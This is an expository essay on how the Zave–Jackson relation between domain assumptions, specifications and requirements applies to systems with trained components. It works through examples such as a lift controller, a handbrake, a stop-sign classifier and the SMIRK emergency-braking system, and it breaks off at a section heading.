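# When a system that contains a trained model can be said to meet its requirements

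## Requirements, domain assumptions and specifications

Requirements engineering is the branch of software and systems engineering that deals with what a system is for. Its practitioners find out what stakeholders want from a system, write this down precisely enough to check, and work out whether a proposed machine would achieve it. Stakeholders include customers and users and, for a car, nearby pedestrians.

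Comparing the machine with its own description does not settle the matter. A machine can do exactly what its designers wrote down and still leave the stakeholders without the thing they wanted, because the designers misjudged the world around it. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson built a framework on this observation in the 1990s. In her own account of the work, Zave describes how it matured into a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". The framework rests on a relation that Zamansky, Hadar and Berry (2016), in *Reasoning about Inconsistency in RE*, call the Zave–Jackson validation formula:

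D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement, D the domain assumptions and S the specification. The relation holds if R is true in every situation in which D and S are both true.

This approach began with programs that people write line by line. Many systems now contain a part that learns its behaviour from data, such as a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images. Nobody can list the correct output of such a part for every input. The relation still applies, but each of its terms is harder to write down, and "the system satisfies its requirement" can mean at least three things.

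### What each letter describes

A requirement is a condition that stakeholders want to hold in the world, and engineers state it in terms of the world rather than the machine. For a lift, one requirement is that the car comes to a floor after somebody presses the button there. Domain assumptions are statements about the world that hold whatever the machine does, for example that the car can only move vertically in its shaft. A specification describes what the machine does at its interface with the world.

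Notation varies. Some authors write ⊨, which means R is true wherever the left-hand side is true, and others write ⊢, which means R is provable from the left-hand side. Some use W (world) or K (knowledge) instead of D for the domain assumptions, and *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses E (environment).

Jackson distinguishes the statements using two terms from traditional grammar. A requirement is in the optative mood, which expresses wishes, and a domain assumption is in the indicative mood, which expresses facts. A specification is also optative. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that condenses the 1997 paper's definitions, describes it as a wish that somebody can implement directly. The indicative statements have to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, which may differ from the world the engineers studied. Jackson gives the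 examples of traffic patterns and human habits, which a new system can change in ways that are hard to predict.

The statements also differ in vocabulary, which is why a specification alone never guarantees a requirement. The machine and the world interact only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both. A lift controller shares the switching of the motor and the state of the floor sensors with the world, but not the position of the car. Its specification can therefore refer only to the motor and sensors, while the requirement is about where the car stops.

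Jackson's figures show how D closes the gap. The sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. A rising car coasts a further 8 inches after the motor goes off. Suppose the specification is to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait until the sensor at the wanted floor comes on, and then switch the motor off. The car then stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough for a passenger to step out. Without the assumption about coasting, nobody can deduce from the program where the car will stop. If that assumption is false, for example because somebody has fitted a heavier car, the same program is still correct, but it stops the car too far from the floor for passengers to get out.

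Jackson insists that D and S must entail R, not just imply it. The implication "if D and S, then R" would be another claim about the world, which engineers could assert without proving it. Entailment means that R follows from D and S with no further knowledge. If the deduction needs another fact about the world, the engineers have to write that fact into D, where a colleague can examine and challenge it.

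Some requirements cannot be met by any specification unless the environment changes. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. With ordinary lift equipment, no machine can ensure this, because the signals it receives don't identify individual passengers. The customer would first have to add equipment that can tell passengers apart.

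### A handbrake and an air conditioner

In an example that van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, carries through a whole paper, engineers want to spare drivers the trouble of releasing the handbrake by hand. The brake should come off when the driver wants to start, and only then. No sensor detects what a driver wants, so the designers go by the speed of the motor. Slightly simplified, their argument uses these statements:

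- R: the handbrake is off if and only if the driver wants to start.
- D1: the driver presses the accelerator pedal if and only if the driver wants to start.
- D2: the motor speeds up if and only if the driver presses the pedal.
- D3: the variable motor.Regime has the value "up" if and only if the motor speeds up.
- D4: the handbrake is off if and only if the variable handBrakeCtrl has the value "off".
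- S: the controller gives handBrakeCtrl the value "off" if and only if motor.Regime has the value "up".

The proof is valid and works by substitution. Wanting to start is equivalent to pressing the pedal (D1), which is equivalent to the motor speeding up (D2), which is equivalent to the reading "up" (D3), which is equivalent to the command "off" (S), which is equivalent to the brake being off (D4). R follows from these equivalences.

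On a hot day, the air conditioner starts and the motor speeds up without the driver pressing the pedal, so D2 is false. The sensor correctly reads "up", the controller correctly commands "off", and the brake releases although the driver wanted to stay put. The system therefore fails R even though the software fully meets S.

Van Lamsweerde links several such arguments into a tree, which shows where the failure occurred. One intermediate requirement is that the handbrake is released if the motor speeds up. That requirement held throughout, so a test team that checked the controller against it would have reported a success even on the hot day. Only the requirement above it, about the driver's wish, failed, because an assumption linking the two levels, unrelated to software, did not hold.

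He offers two kinds of repair. The first weakens the rule so that the brake is off if and only if the motor speeds up and the air conditioner is not the cause. But if the machine can detect only that the air conditioner is running, it will keep the brake on when a driver wants to leave on a hot day. The second drops the motor from the argument and gives the driver a button or a voice command. This replaces D2 with a new assumption about buttons or voices, since every design depends on some assumptions in D.

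The assumptions in D also differ in kind. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes domain properties, which follow from natural laws; domain hypotheses, which could turn out false (his example is that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees); and expectations, which prescribe behaviour that the machine cannot enforce. D1 contains the expectation that drivers will press the pedal when they want to start. If they don't, the remedy may be a manual or a training course rather than code.

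Aviation supplies a case with real casualties. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, writes out the argument, which he too takes from Jackson. An aircraft's reverse thrust, the braking force from its engines, should be available only while the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense "moving on the runway", so the specification enables reverse thrust if and only if sensors on the wheels send pulses. Two assumptions make the connection: the pulses come if and only if the wheels turn, and the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the touchdown, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed, and van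 Lamsweerde says only that the wrong assumption about the wheels "might" explain the accident, so it would be too much to hang the whole event on one line of D. As an illustration of the relation it is still hard to better. (Easterbrook's requirement, read strictly, forbids reverse thrust in the air and nowhere demands it on the ground. What failed at Warsaw was the half that his sentence leaves unstated.)

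### Assumptions that nothing can fulfil

D, S ⊨ R means that there is no situation in which D and S are true and R is false. If D and S contradict each other, or D contradicts itself, there is no situation in which both are true, so the relation holds for every R, including the opposite of the one the stakeholders asked for. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and a requirement that a system satisfies in this way is trivially satisfied.

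A team can easily make its domain assumptions contradict each other. For example, the handbrake team might learn about the air conditioner and add two true statements to D: the motor speeds up when the air conditioner starts, and the air conditioner sometimes starts while the driver's foot is off the pedal. If the team forgets to delete D2, under which the motor speeds up only if the driver presses the pedal, no car can fulfil D. The team could then use a theorem prover to prove that the brake comes off exactly when the driver wants to start, but also that the brake never comes off.

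S can also conflict with D. In Jackson's lift, the car comes to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor, where the sensor is still on. Suppose a specification required the machine to cut the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, and also required the sensor to be off once the car has stopped. That specification could not be met in that shaft. Van Lamsweerde therefore includes consistency in his reading of the formula: the requirement follows if the machine meets the specification, the assumptions and domain properties hold, and all these statements are consistent with each other.

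The domain assumptions D can be consistent and still describe a world that hardly ever occurs, such as one where every pedestrian is in full view, every road is dry and every driver is attentive. A proof under such assumptions is sound, but it covers almost none of the situations in which people will use the system. Engineers therefore have to ask in which situations D is true, as well as whether it can be true at all.

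### The operational design domain and the learned component

The same machine can satisfy a requirement in one place and fail it in another. Easterbrook gives the example of a password lock on a door that should admit only authorised people. The specification is to unlock the door when somebody enters a valid password. This satisfies the requirement only if authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret, which is roughly true in an office. In a care home for the elderly, where residents forget their passwords and so share them, the assumption is false and the lock fails to meet the requirement, even though S and R are the same in both buildings.

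For automated vehicles and similar systems, engineers state the conditions under which the system is meant to work and for which they make the satisfaction claim. This set of conditions is called the operational design domain, or ODD. An ODD for an automatic braking system might include city streets, speeds up to 50 km/h, daylight, rain and moderate fog. The ODD is part of D, which also contains whatever the engineers assume to be true within those conditions, such as how quickly a car stops on wet asphalt.

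*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies D, S ⊨ R to systems with machine learning and treats the domain as a space of parameters. It writes D(θ) for one concrete setting, such as a child crossing from the left in fog, and checks the requirement setting by setting. A failure in a setting that the domain assumptions admit is a valid violation and counts against the system. The paper calls a failure outside the assumptions spurious. The word is a little unfortunate, since a car that hits a pedestrian in fog thicker than the ODD allows still causes real injury. A spurious failure does not refute the claim the engineers made, but it may well show that they drew the boundary in the wrong place, or too vaguely to tell whether the fog fell inside it.

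A learned component is a part of the system whose input-output behaviour comes from fitting a function to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In the braking system that Bennaceur and colleagues study, the pedestrian detector is learned, while ordinary deterministic code decides when to brake. The detector affects the requirements, the domain assumptions and the specification.

Using a learned component most visibly affects the specification, S. A programmer can write down when the brake should engage, but nobody can write down, for every possible image, whether it shows a pedestrian. If somebody could, training would be unnecessary. The specification therefore has to cover the data, the trained model, the thresholds and the control logic, though exactly what belongs in it is a separate question.

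When a system contains a trained model, some of the assumptions in D are implicit. The author of a hand-written braking rule can list the assumptions behind it. A detector trained on pictures of adults in daylight depends on the assumption that the people it has to detect will look like those adults, which nobody may have written down or even thought of. Bennaceur and colleagues locate such implicit assumptions in the training distribution, the operating environment and the way the model represents its inputs. They add that these assumptions can become false over time, even if the software stays the same.

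R can still say that the car should not hit pedestrians, but engineers have to refine it considerably before it applies to a detector. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists what the phrase "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the body a parked car may hide, and how many images in a row the detector can get wrong before the car does something unsafe. Somebody has to answer the last question with a number, and in doing so accepts in advance that the detector will make mistakes.

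### Three readings of "satisfied"

Once engineers expect mistakes, they have to decide how mistakes bear on satisfaction. Burton gives three formulas, and each corresponds to a different reading of the claim that a learned component does its job. The first is a contract:

∀i. A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Universal satisfaction means that for every input i that fulfils the assumptions A, the output M(i) fulfils the guarantee G. This has the same form as D, S ⊨ R, where A comes from the domain assumptions and M corresponds to the specification. A single input that fulfils A but produces an output that violates G refutes it. Burton's M is the whole machine-learning system, including any processing after the model, so the model may err without breaking the contract if a later step catches the error.

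G concerns the output of a component, whereas R concerns people on a road, so the engineers need further assumptions to get from G to R, for instance that the brakes work and that the car is slow enough to stop after a detection. The argument has the same structure as the handbrake tree, with a detector at the bottom. Burton also notes that somebody must argue separately that the assumptions in A are valid and stay valid during operation, but he leaves that argument aside.

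If A is empty, no input fulfils the assumptions, so the contract's "if" is never true and the contract holds trivially. A contradictory D has the same effect.

For realistic systems Burton does not expect anyone to prove the contract over all inputs. He turns instead to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles that covers harm from the limits of a function and not from broken parts, and that asks for quantitative acceptance criteria. His second formula gives each input a probability P(i) of turning up within the ODD and compares two sums:

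P(G | A) = (total probability of inputs that fulfil both A and G) ÷ (total probability of inputs that fulfil A) ≥ AC

The left-hand side is the probability that the guarantee holds, given that the assumptions hold. AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest such probability that the stakeholders will tolerate. This is probabilistic satisfaction. A system can fail on many inputs and satisfy its requirement in this sense, provided those inputs are rare. (An empty A no longer slips through, incidentally. The formula then divides by zero, and somebody will notice.)

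The difficulty lies in P. For a system as complex as automated driving, Burton writes, nobody can ever characterise the input distribution perfectly, so every stated failure rate is an approximation. His third formula puts counting in the place of probability:

λ = (number of sampled inputs that fulfil A but not G) ÷ (number of sampled inputs that fulfil A), with 1 − λ > AC

In measured satisfaction, the team runs the system on a finite sample, counts the failures and compares the success rate with the target. Machine learning developers do this routinely when they report accuracy on a test set. Burton presents the measured rate as a proxy for the probability of success. Because the formula treats all inputs as equally likely, he asks for test inputs that reflect the distribution expected in operation.

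Passing a test is evidence of probabilistic satisfaction, but it can mislead even when the sample is fair. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time and the criterion is 99.5%, so it should fail. In a test on 200 independently drawn images, it has about a 40% chance of making at most one mistake and so reaching the target. With 2,000 images, that chance falls to about 1%. Stricter criteria need larger samples, and the failure rates that people want from cars and aircraft require very large ones.

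An overall error rate also does not show whether failures are scattered or clustered. Burton points out that later processing can filter out scattered errors more easily than consecutive ones. In a car that captures dozens of images of each pedestrian, a detector that misses one image in a hundred may be harmless if its misses are scattered, but another detector with the same rate may miss the same pedestrian in every image. One answer is to write a tolerance for isolated errors into G. Burton's example requires correct detection of each pedestrian within critical range in any sequence of N images, and leaves the engineers to choose N. A universal contract over sequences can then hold even if the detector gets some single images wrong.

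The probabilistic reading is older than its use for trained models. *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2004) developed it for goals that a system cannot meet in every case. The paper's main example is the London Ambulance Service, which government standards required to reach the scene within 14 minutes in at least 95% of cases and within 8 minutes in at least 50%. The paper gives the rates achieved at the time as 80% and 35%. Letier and van Lamsweerde leave the goal unchanged (an ambulance arrives within 14 minutes), but they define the response time as a random variable and set a target for the probability that it stays under the limit.

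They were reacting against a habit of scoring goals with numbers that nobody could check, such as saying that "fast intervention" is satisfied to degree 0.7. Their own numbers refer to something countable, so each probability needs a stated sample space, the set of cases over which it is counted. Their example is a water alarm in a mine. The alarm should sound when the water reaches a critical level, and the target is one failure per 10,000 times this happens. It should otherwise stay silent, and the target is one false alarm per 1,000 eight-hour shifts. Both numbers describe the same device, but averaging them into an accuracy would make no sense because they are counted over different sets of cases. Similarly, a pedestrian detector's rate per image, rate per pedestrian and rate per hour of driving are three different claims.

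Probabilities also make it harder to argue from components to the requirement. Under the universal reading, engineers can chain arguments by logic alone, but under the probabilistic reading they also need to know how failures depend on each other. Suppose a mine's pump and alarm each fail in 1% of floods. If the failures are independent, both fail in one flood out of 10,000. If a single faulty sensor causes both failures, it is one out of 100. Letier and van Lamsweerde found this flaw in their own mine design, where the pump and alarm relied on the same water sensor, and they call its effect on the miners' safety disastrous. Van Lamsweerde later conceded that satisfaction arguments get much more complicated with probabilistic requirements and that engineers have little support for them.

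### One domain, two verdicts

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. It does not specify how often each condition will occur, because a set does not include a probability distribution over its members.

Take a pedestrian detector that is right 99.9% of the time in clear air and 90% of the time in fog. The ODD includes both, and the acceptance criterion is 99.5%. If fog makes up 1% of operation, the detector is right in

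0.99 × 99.9% + 0.01 × 90% = 99.8%

of cases, and it meets the criterion. If fog makes up 20% of operation, it is right in

0.80 × 99.9% + 0.20 × 90% = 97.9%

of cases, and it misses the criterion by a wide margin. The tipping point lies at about 4% fog. A carmaker could sell the same car in two towns, with the same software and the same ODD on paper, and satisfy the requirement in the dry town and violate it in the one by the river.

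Under the universal reading, the detector fails in both towns because it makes mistakes in both. Under the measured reading, the verdict depends on the test set. A test set with 1% foggy images yields 99.8% on average, and this figure will also appear in the documentation of the cars by the river. A team that collected as many foggy images as clear ones would measure about 95% and reject a detector that is good enough for the dry town. Both teams calculated correctly, but each built an assumption about the weather into its choice of images. That assumption should be written down in D, next to the ODD.

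The engineers can depend less on the weather forecast by requiring the detector to reach 99.5% in each condition separately, in fog as well as in clear air. The claim is then universal over conditions and probabilistic within each of them. Burton's list of possible guarantees includes a similar one, an equal distribution of errors across classes of input. The detector above fails the per-condition requirement in both towns because it reaches only 90% in fog, which is also the relevant figure for a pedestrian in fog. But somebody has to decide which conditions to separate. The detector may perform worse on children in fog than on adults in fog, for example, and the conditions can be divided further for as long as the engineers have time and data.

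Removing fog from the ODD would raise the detector to 99.9% without improving its output on any image. This is legitimate if the car does refuse to drive in fog, but it changes the claim, as does lowering the criterion. Bennaceur and colleagues therefore separate revisions of D or R from changes to S, which aim to make the original claim true. A data change means retraining the model on altered data, for instance with foggy images added. A model change alters the trained function by other means, such as changing its weights, network design, training objective or decision threshold. A system architecture change keeps the model as it is and alters the system around it, for instance by adding a radar check or making the car slow down in fog.

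## A stop-sign classifier: what counts as the specification of a trained component

A programmer who has built a lift controller can check the finished program against S. Nobody can write such an S for a classifier that finds stop signs in photographs. "Return only images that contain stop signs" is clear, but a developer can't use it to work out which images those are. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, asks what S could be instead if people still want to use it to decide whether a classifier does its job.

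He works through an example. A classifier receives 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, and 190 of these really do contain one. Three measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of the images with a sign that the classifier returns: 190 ÷ 200 = 95%.
- Precision is the share of the returned images that contain a sign: 190 ÷ 400 = 47.5%.
- Summarization is the share of the input that the classifier removes, so that nobody has to look at it: 1 − 400 ÷ 1,000 = 60%.

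### The same numbers in an archive and in a car

Suppose a team uses this classifier to collect training images for another classifier, and people check everything it returns. If they searched all 1,000 images by hand, they would look at five images for every sign they found. With the classifier, they check only the 400 images it returns, or about two for every sign. Checking the 210 false alarms is somewhat tedious, but people remove them before the images reach the training set. Berry accepts the classifier for this purpose if recall after checking is higher than that of people who do the whole task by hand, and if checking takes less time than doing the whole task by hand.

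In a moving car, nobody has time to check an image before the car has to brake. With a precision of 47.5%, more than half of the classifier's detections would be false, and a car that stopped for them could surprise the drivers behind and cause collisions. Berry therefore rejects the classifier for the car, although the software, the training data and all three numbers are the same.

But Berry's example does not quite pass his own test. Checking removes false alarms, but it cannot recover the ten signs among the 600 images that nobody looks at, so recall stays at 95%. Berry guesses that people reach about 99% on this task, and says the guess should be tested. If he is right, the classifier fails even when it is used to collect training images. It passes only if people who go through 1,000 photographs miss more than one sign in twenty, which is plausible.

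Precision also depends on how common stop signs are. The classifier raises a false alarm on 210 of the 800 images without a sign, or about 26%. On a road where one image in a hundred shows a sign, the same false-alarm rate and recall would give a precision of about 3.5%. A precision target therefore needs an assumption in D about how often signs appear.

### Measures, acceptable values and context

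Berry says that S consists of measures, acceptable values for them, and the facts about the context of use needed to interpret them. The acceptable values may be the levels humans achieve. The context determines which measure matters more when a developer can raise one only by lowering another, and whether people have time to check the output. He also includes in S any data the component needs, such as its training data. His R is to return only images that contain stop signs, as well as a human would. D contains the remaining facts about the world, including that the training data are true and representative.

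Whether the system meets R then becomes an empirical judgement. Berry notes that it was always partly empirical, because D and R are about the world and no proof can establish that D is true. Whether an ordinary program implements S is at least a matter of logic, but with a trained component somebody has to run it on labelled images and count the results, which is measured satisfaction. Choosing what to count takes some expertise. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed four data scientists and concluded that requirements engineers have to understand performance measures to state good functional requirements.

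Berry goes further and says that the decision will not be a simple yes or no. He asks, for instance, what should happen if one measure just misses its threshold while the others beat theirs. But a team can write a rule for such cases before it sees any results, and the rule will then give a yes or a no. If the team waits, it will be tempted to choose the answer that lets its classifier pass.

A greater weakness is that Berry's R concerns images, whereas people on the road want the car to stop at stop signs and not to brake without reason. A classifier with human recall and precision could still cause more accidents than a human does, contrary to Berry's argument. A driver who overlooks a sign at 60 metres may well see it at 40, but a sticker on the sign may make a classifier miss it in every image.

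The choice of what to measure matters in medicine too. Berry describes a start-up with several classifiers for medical decisions. Each has a precision close to the human level, but none has a recall above 50%. The cases they find overlap only a little, so he suggests running all of them and pooling the answers. If S set a recall target for each classifier, all of them would fail, but the pooled output might pass. (The false alarms would pool as well, so the start-up would have to measure precision again.)

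Facts about context are only useful if somebody records them. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 machine learning practitioners for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* and found that these practitioners tend to deal with assumptions reactively and record them vaguely. A team that works this way may set a precise recall target even though nobody can say what use of the classifier it was for.

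### The trained weights as S

A team could avoid thresholds by declaring the trained model to be the specification. The weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the network design and the code that runs the network together determine an output for every possible image, so this S is complete and exact.

If the weights are the specification S, the component also cannot violate it, because S describes whatever the component does. A classifier that takes every red balloon for a stop sign still conforms to S. Engineers normally check whether the component does what S prescribes, and separately whether D and S guarantee R. With the weights as S, the first check always passes, so everything the engineers wanted to find out depends on the second, which is whether a system that contains exactly this function brings about what the stakeholders want.

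A description of the whole system has to include the trained model, so retraining the model changes the description and may change whether the system meets its requirements. But an engineer can't use the weights as a target for training or as grounds for rejecting a model. Reading them doesn't help much either, since they are millions of numbers that apply to pixels rather than signs.

In their seminar slides *SE4AI Requirements and Risks*, El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020) present the model as "just a Specification". They add that if the implementation is correct but the result is wrong, the model may be the wrong one. But calling a model wrong requires a standard other than the model.

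### The training data as S

Christian Kästner argued in 2020 that machine learning is requirements engineering. In Berry's summary, developers who shape the training data to get the behaviour they want are doing requirements work, not implementation. When they check with the customer that the data lead to the right behaviour, they are validating requirements. The training data therefore become part of the specification.

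This is a useful way to look at mistakes. If no training image shows a sign under snow, the gap resembles a case someone forgot to include in a specification, and the remedy is to ask stakeholders what else the car will meet. But this view fails as a full account of S, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives the main reasons. A specification constrains a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set is finite and may not be representative. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the training set may contain very few of them. Training also cannot count as verification, because the model is "correct by construction" on the training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. A program that stored every training image with its label and answered "no" to all other images would meet this S perfectly.

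Training data can also be wrong. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues describe annotated road videos in which some labels break obvious rules, for example by marking a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing. A model should not reproduce these errors, and a team that corrects them is relying on a requirement that is not in the data.

A team can put requirements on the data into S, such as which kinds of sign, weather and distance the images must cover. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes this as common practice and calls the result a partial design specification. But Heyn, Mao and colleagues, in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, call specifying data requirements an open challenge and propose building causal models to bring domain knowledge into the design systematically.

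### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki examined ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles that deals with malfunctions and lists 83 methods for software. They calculated that about half of the standard's verification and testing methods no longer apply without a specification, even if engineers can read the implementation.

One recommendation is that a team check whether it needs a trained model before training one. Nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and write a program that does this using radar or similar sensors. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so this may be enough for a car to avoid hitting people. It is not enough if the car cannot avoid a collision and has to choose between a person and a bin.

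Where a team does need a trained component, Salay and Czarnecki ask for the strongest partial specification it can write, together with requirements on the data. A partial specification is a constraint that all input-output pairs must satisfy but that leaves some outputs open. It may be a sufficient condition (anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, connected properly and standing up, is a pedestrian) or a necessary one (a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall). It may also be an invariant, a change g to the input that must not alter the output of the function F:

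∀I. F(g(I)) = F(I)

For a stop-sign classifier, g might darken the image a little or add some snow.

Such conditions are hard to get right. A shop-window mannequin meets the sufficient condition for a pedestrian, and Salay and Czarnecki mention mannequins when they discuss constraints from context. They qualify both conditions with "with high likelihood", which turns a universal claim into a probabilistic one. They also point out that a rule about legs and torsos only replaces one undefined concept with several others, because someone still has to define a leg in terms of pixels. One of their invariants, shifting the image one pixel to the right, fails if a tester applies it often enough, because it still requires the answer "pedestrian" after the pedestrian has left the frame.

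Testers can partly remedy these problems, for instance by limiting an invariant to images in which the object stays visible. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) introduces a language, Nomos, for writing such limits as preconditions. A tester states how several inputs must relate to each other, runs the model on them, and checks a postcondition on the outputs.

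Partial specifications are useful because they can expose errors without anyone knowing the correct answer. Giunchiglia and colleagues report a test of six video-recognition models against 243 logical rules about road scenes, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. The models assigned each object labels from a set of 41. At least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule, whatever confidence threshold the testers set for accepting a label. One model labelled a traffic light red in one frame and both red and green in the next.

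Satisfying the invariants proves much less about a classifier than violating them does. A stop-sign classifier that always answers "no" satisfies every invariant, because no change to the image alters its output. A partial specification can rule out this classifier only if it also includes a condition under which the answer must be "yes", and writing that condition leads back to the problem of defining a stop sign.

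### Benchmarks for concepts

A team could use an agreed list of what a concept covers instead of a definition. In *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, Rahimi et al. (2019) propose extracting a "universally accepted benchmark" for hard-to-specify concepts such as "pedestrian", and using it to find gaps in the data and the model. Berry quotes the kind of specification they have in mind, which requires the component to detect pedestrians on foot, on a scooter and in a wheelchair.

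He doubts that this solves the problem. He cannot see how they derive the sentence from the words "a pedestrian detector component", or why that sentence should be easier to verify than a requirement to locate pedestrians to within half a metre. He acknowledges that a four-page paper may have left out essential steps.

The doubt about the derivation is fair, but the list is more useful than he acknowledges. A team that reads "wheelchair" can search its data for wheelchairs and may find none. It can also report recall for wheelchair users separately. The list has no required detection rate, so "able to detect" could mean once or nearly always. With a threshold for each entry, it would become an S of Berry's kind with better coverage, though people could still disagree about what belongs on it.

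### Reliability relative to human vision

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use people to decide which changes to an image a classifier has to tolerate. If frost on a picture doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the classifier's either.

To find out how much frost that is, they showed images to about 2,000 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and brightness, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each, and five people judged every image. They measured visual change as Δv, which runs from 0 (invisible or an improvement) to 1, and looked for the Δv at which human performance drops significantly for each kind of change. With frost, accuracy held until Δv reached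 0.84 on ordinary photographs, but only until 0.61 on a set of much smaller, blurrier ones. The limits therefore apply only to the kind of images the participants saw.

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, is that the classifier be at least as accurate on images altered within the human limit as on the originals. The second, prediction-preservation, is that its answers on the altered images, right or wrong, match its answers on the originals at least as often as they do when the changes are minimal. Testing the second requirement doesn't require correct labels.

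Neither requirement ensures that the classifier is accurate. In one example, a classifier correctly labels one of three original images and two of six altered ones. It satisfies correctness-preservation because its accuracy is 33% on both sets. A usable S would also have to set a minimum accuracy on the original images.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. Some clearly fell short. On the small images, one model's accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Others failed more because of the test's uncertainty than because of their performance. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under noise, a difference of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass with that much uncertainty, it would have had to score a full percentage point higher on noisy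 images than on clean ones, which would put its accuracy above 100%. The sample was insufficient to confirm that ResNet50 meets the requirement, but the test did not show that it violates the requirement.

The test also draws every setting of a change with equal probability. Hu and colleagues concede that this may not suit every use, since heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. A team that adopts their method has to make D reflect the weather its own cars will drive in.

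### Where people are poor judges or disagree

A human benchmark suits stop signs unusually well because they are meant to be recognised by people. But a tumour is there whether or not a radiologist sees it. If radiologists found 70% of tumours, a classifier that found 71% would beat the human level and still miss 29 in every hundred. That comparison may help a hospital choose between radiologists and the classifier for reading scans, but it doesn't establish that 71% is enough for the patients. Where a biopsy or later diagnosis shows whether a tumour was present, the hospital can use that result to measure recall, and set the target according to the consequences of missing a tumour.

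Some tasks do not need a human benchmark. Giunchiglia and colleagues discuss models that predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes within a number of years. Doctors cannot know the right answer in advance, but medical records eventually contain it. Even before then, developers can use a partial specification, which requires that the predicted risk over ten years be no lower than the predicted risk over five. Training a separate model for each period does not guarantee this.

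Hu and colleagues' method works only if people do the task well on the original images. If they could only guess between two answers, they would be right half the time however much frost was added. The measured human limit would then cover every possible change, and the classifier would have to keep its accuracy even on images in which nothing is visible.

Disagreement among the experts is a different difficulty. Berry obtains the human level by scoring each expert against a "gold set", the reference labels that the experts develop. If three of five experts see a stop sign behind a branch and two don't, someone has to settle the label, and the experts on the other side count as wrong. More disagreement therefore lowers the human level and makes it easier for a classifier to reach. Berry also suggests measuring agreement between the classifier and people. This could show that a classifier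 differs from the experts no more than they differ from each other, but not what a car should do in a case like the branch. Stakeholders can decide that the car must slow down whenever at least one expert in five would see a sign, and that decision belongs in R.

### Where the targets come from

Development teams often start from documents they already have. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) examines model cards and data sheets, the standard summaries that developers write about a model or a data set, and uses three established templates to turn their contents into structured requirements. This recovers information that requirements engineers would otherwise miss, especially about data. It needs care, because a model card reports what a model achieved. If a team copies 95% recall from the card into S, the model will meet S because S was taken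 from the model itself, much as it would be if S were the weights.

*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems (2026)* describes a process in which business and technical staff first write down what each learned component must achieve and how they will evaluate it. They can revise this specification as they learn more. This is realistic, since nobody knows beforehand what accuracy the data will support, but a team that lowers a target after a failed test is only changing what it claims about the classifier.

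*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components (2026)* derives the component's requirements from the system around it, even when developers start from a model somebody else trained. It defines the component as the trained model together with the data pipeline that prepares its inputs. For a stop-sign classifier, S would then cover the step that shrinks the camera image, which can erase a distant sign before the model receives it. When the component fails its tests, the results go back to the engineers who designed the system, because they may have asked for something no classifier can do.

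## SMIRK, an open emergency-braking system: from a system requirement to component thresholds

Developers rarely publish how they derived a trained component's thresholds from a requirement on the vehicle, but the developers of SMIRK did. SMIRK is a demonstration system that automatically brakes a car before it hits a pedestrian, and it runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes its requirements, data, tests and safety argument. The team also released the code and about 185 GB of images, so anyone can check the derivation step by step.

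### The system and its simulated road

The car has a radar and a forward-facing camera. When the radar picks up an object, ordinary code calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If this time is below four seconds, the code passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a YOLOv5 neural network with about 7.5 million parameters. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks, and it always brakes at full force.

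The team deliberately kept the ODD small. The roads are single-lane asphalt with clear markings, and they run through open green fields in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h and meets no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The team can enforce all these conditions with a script in a simulator, which no carmaker can do on a real road. Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

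### From the vehicle to the detector

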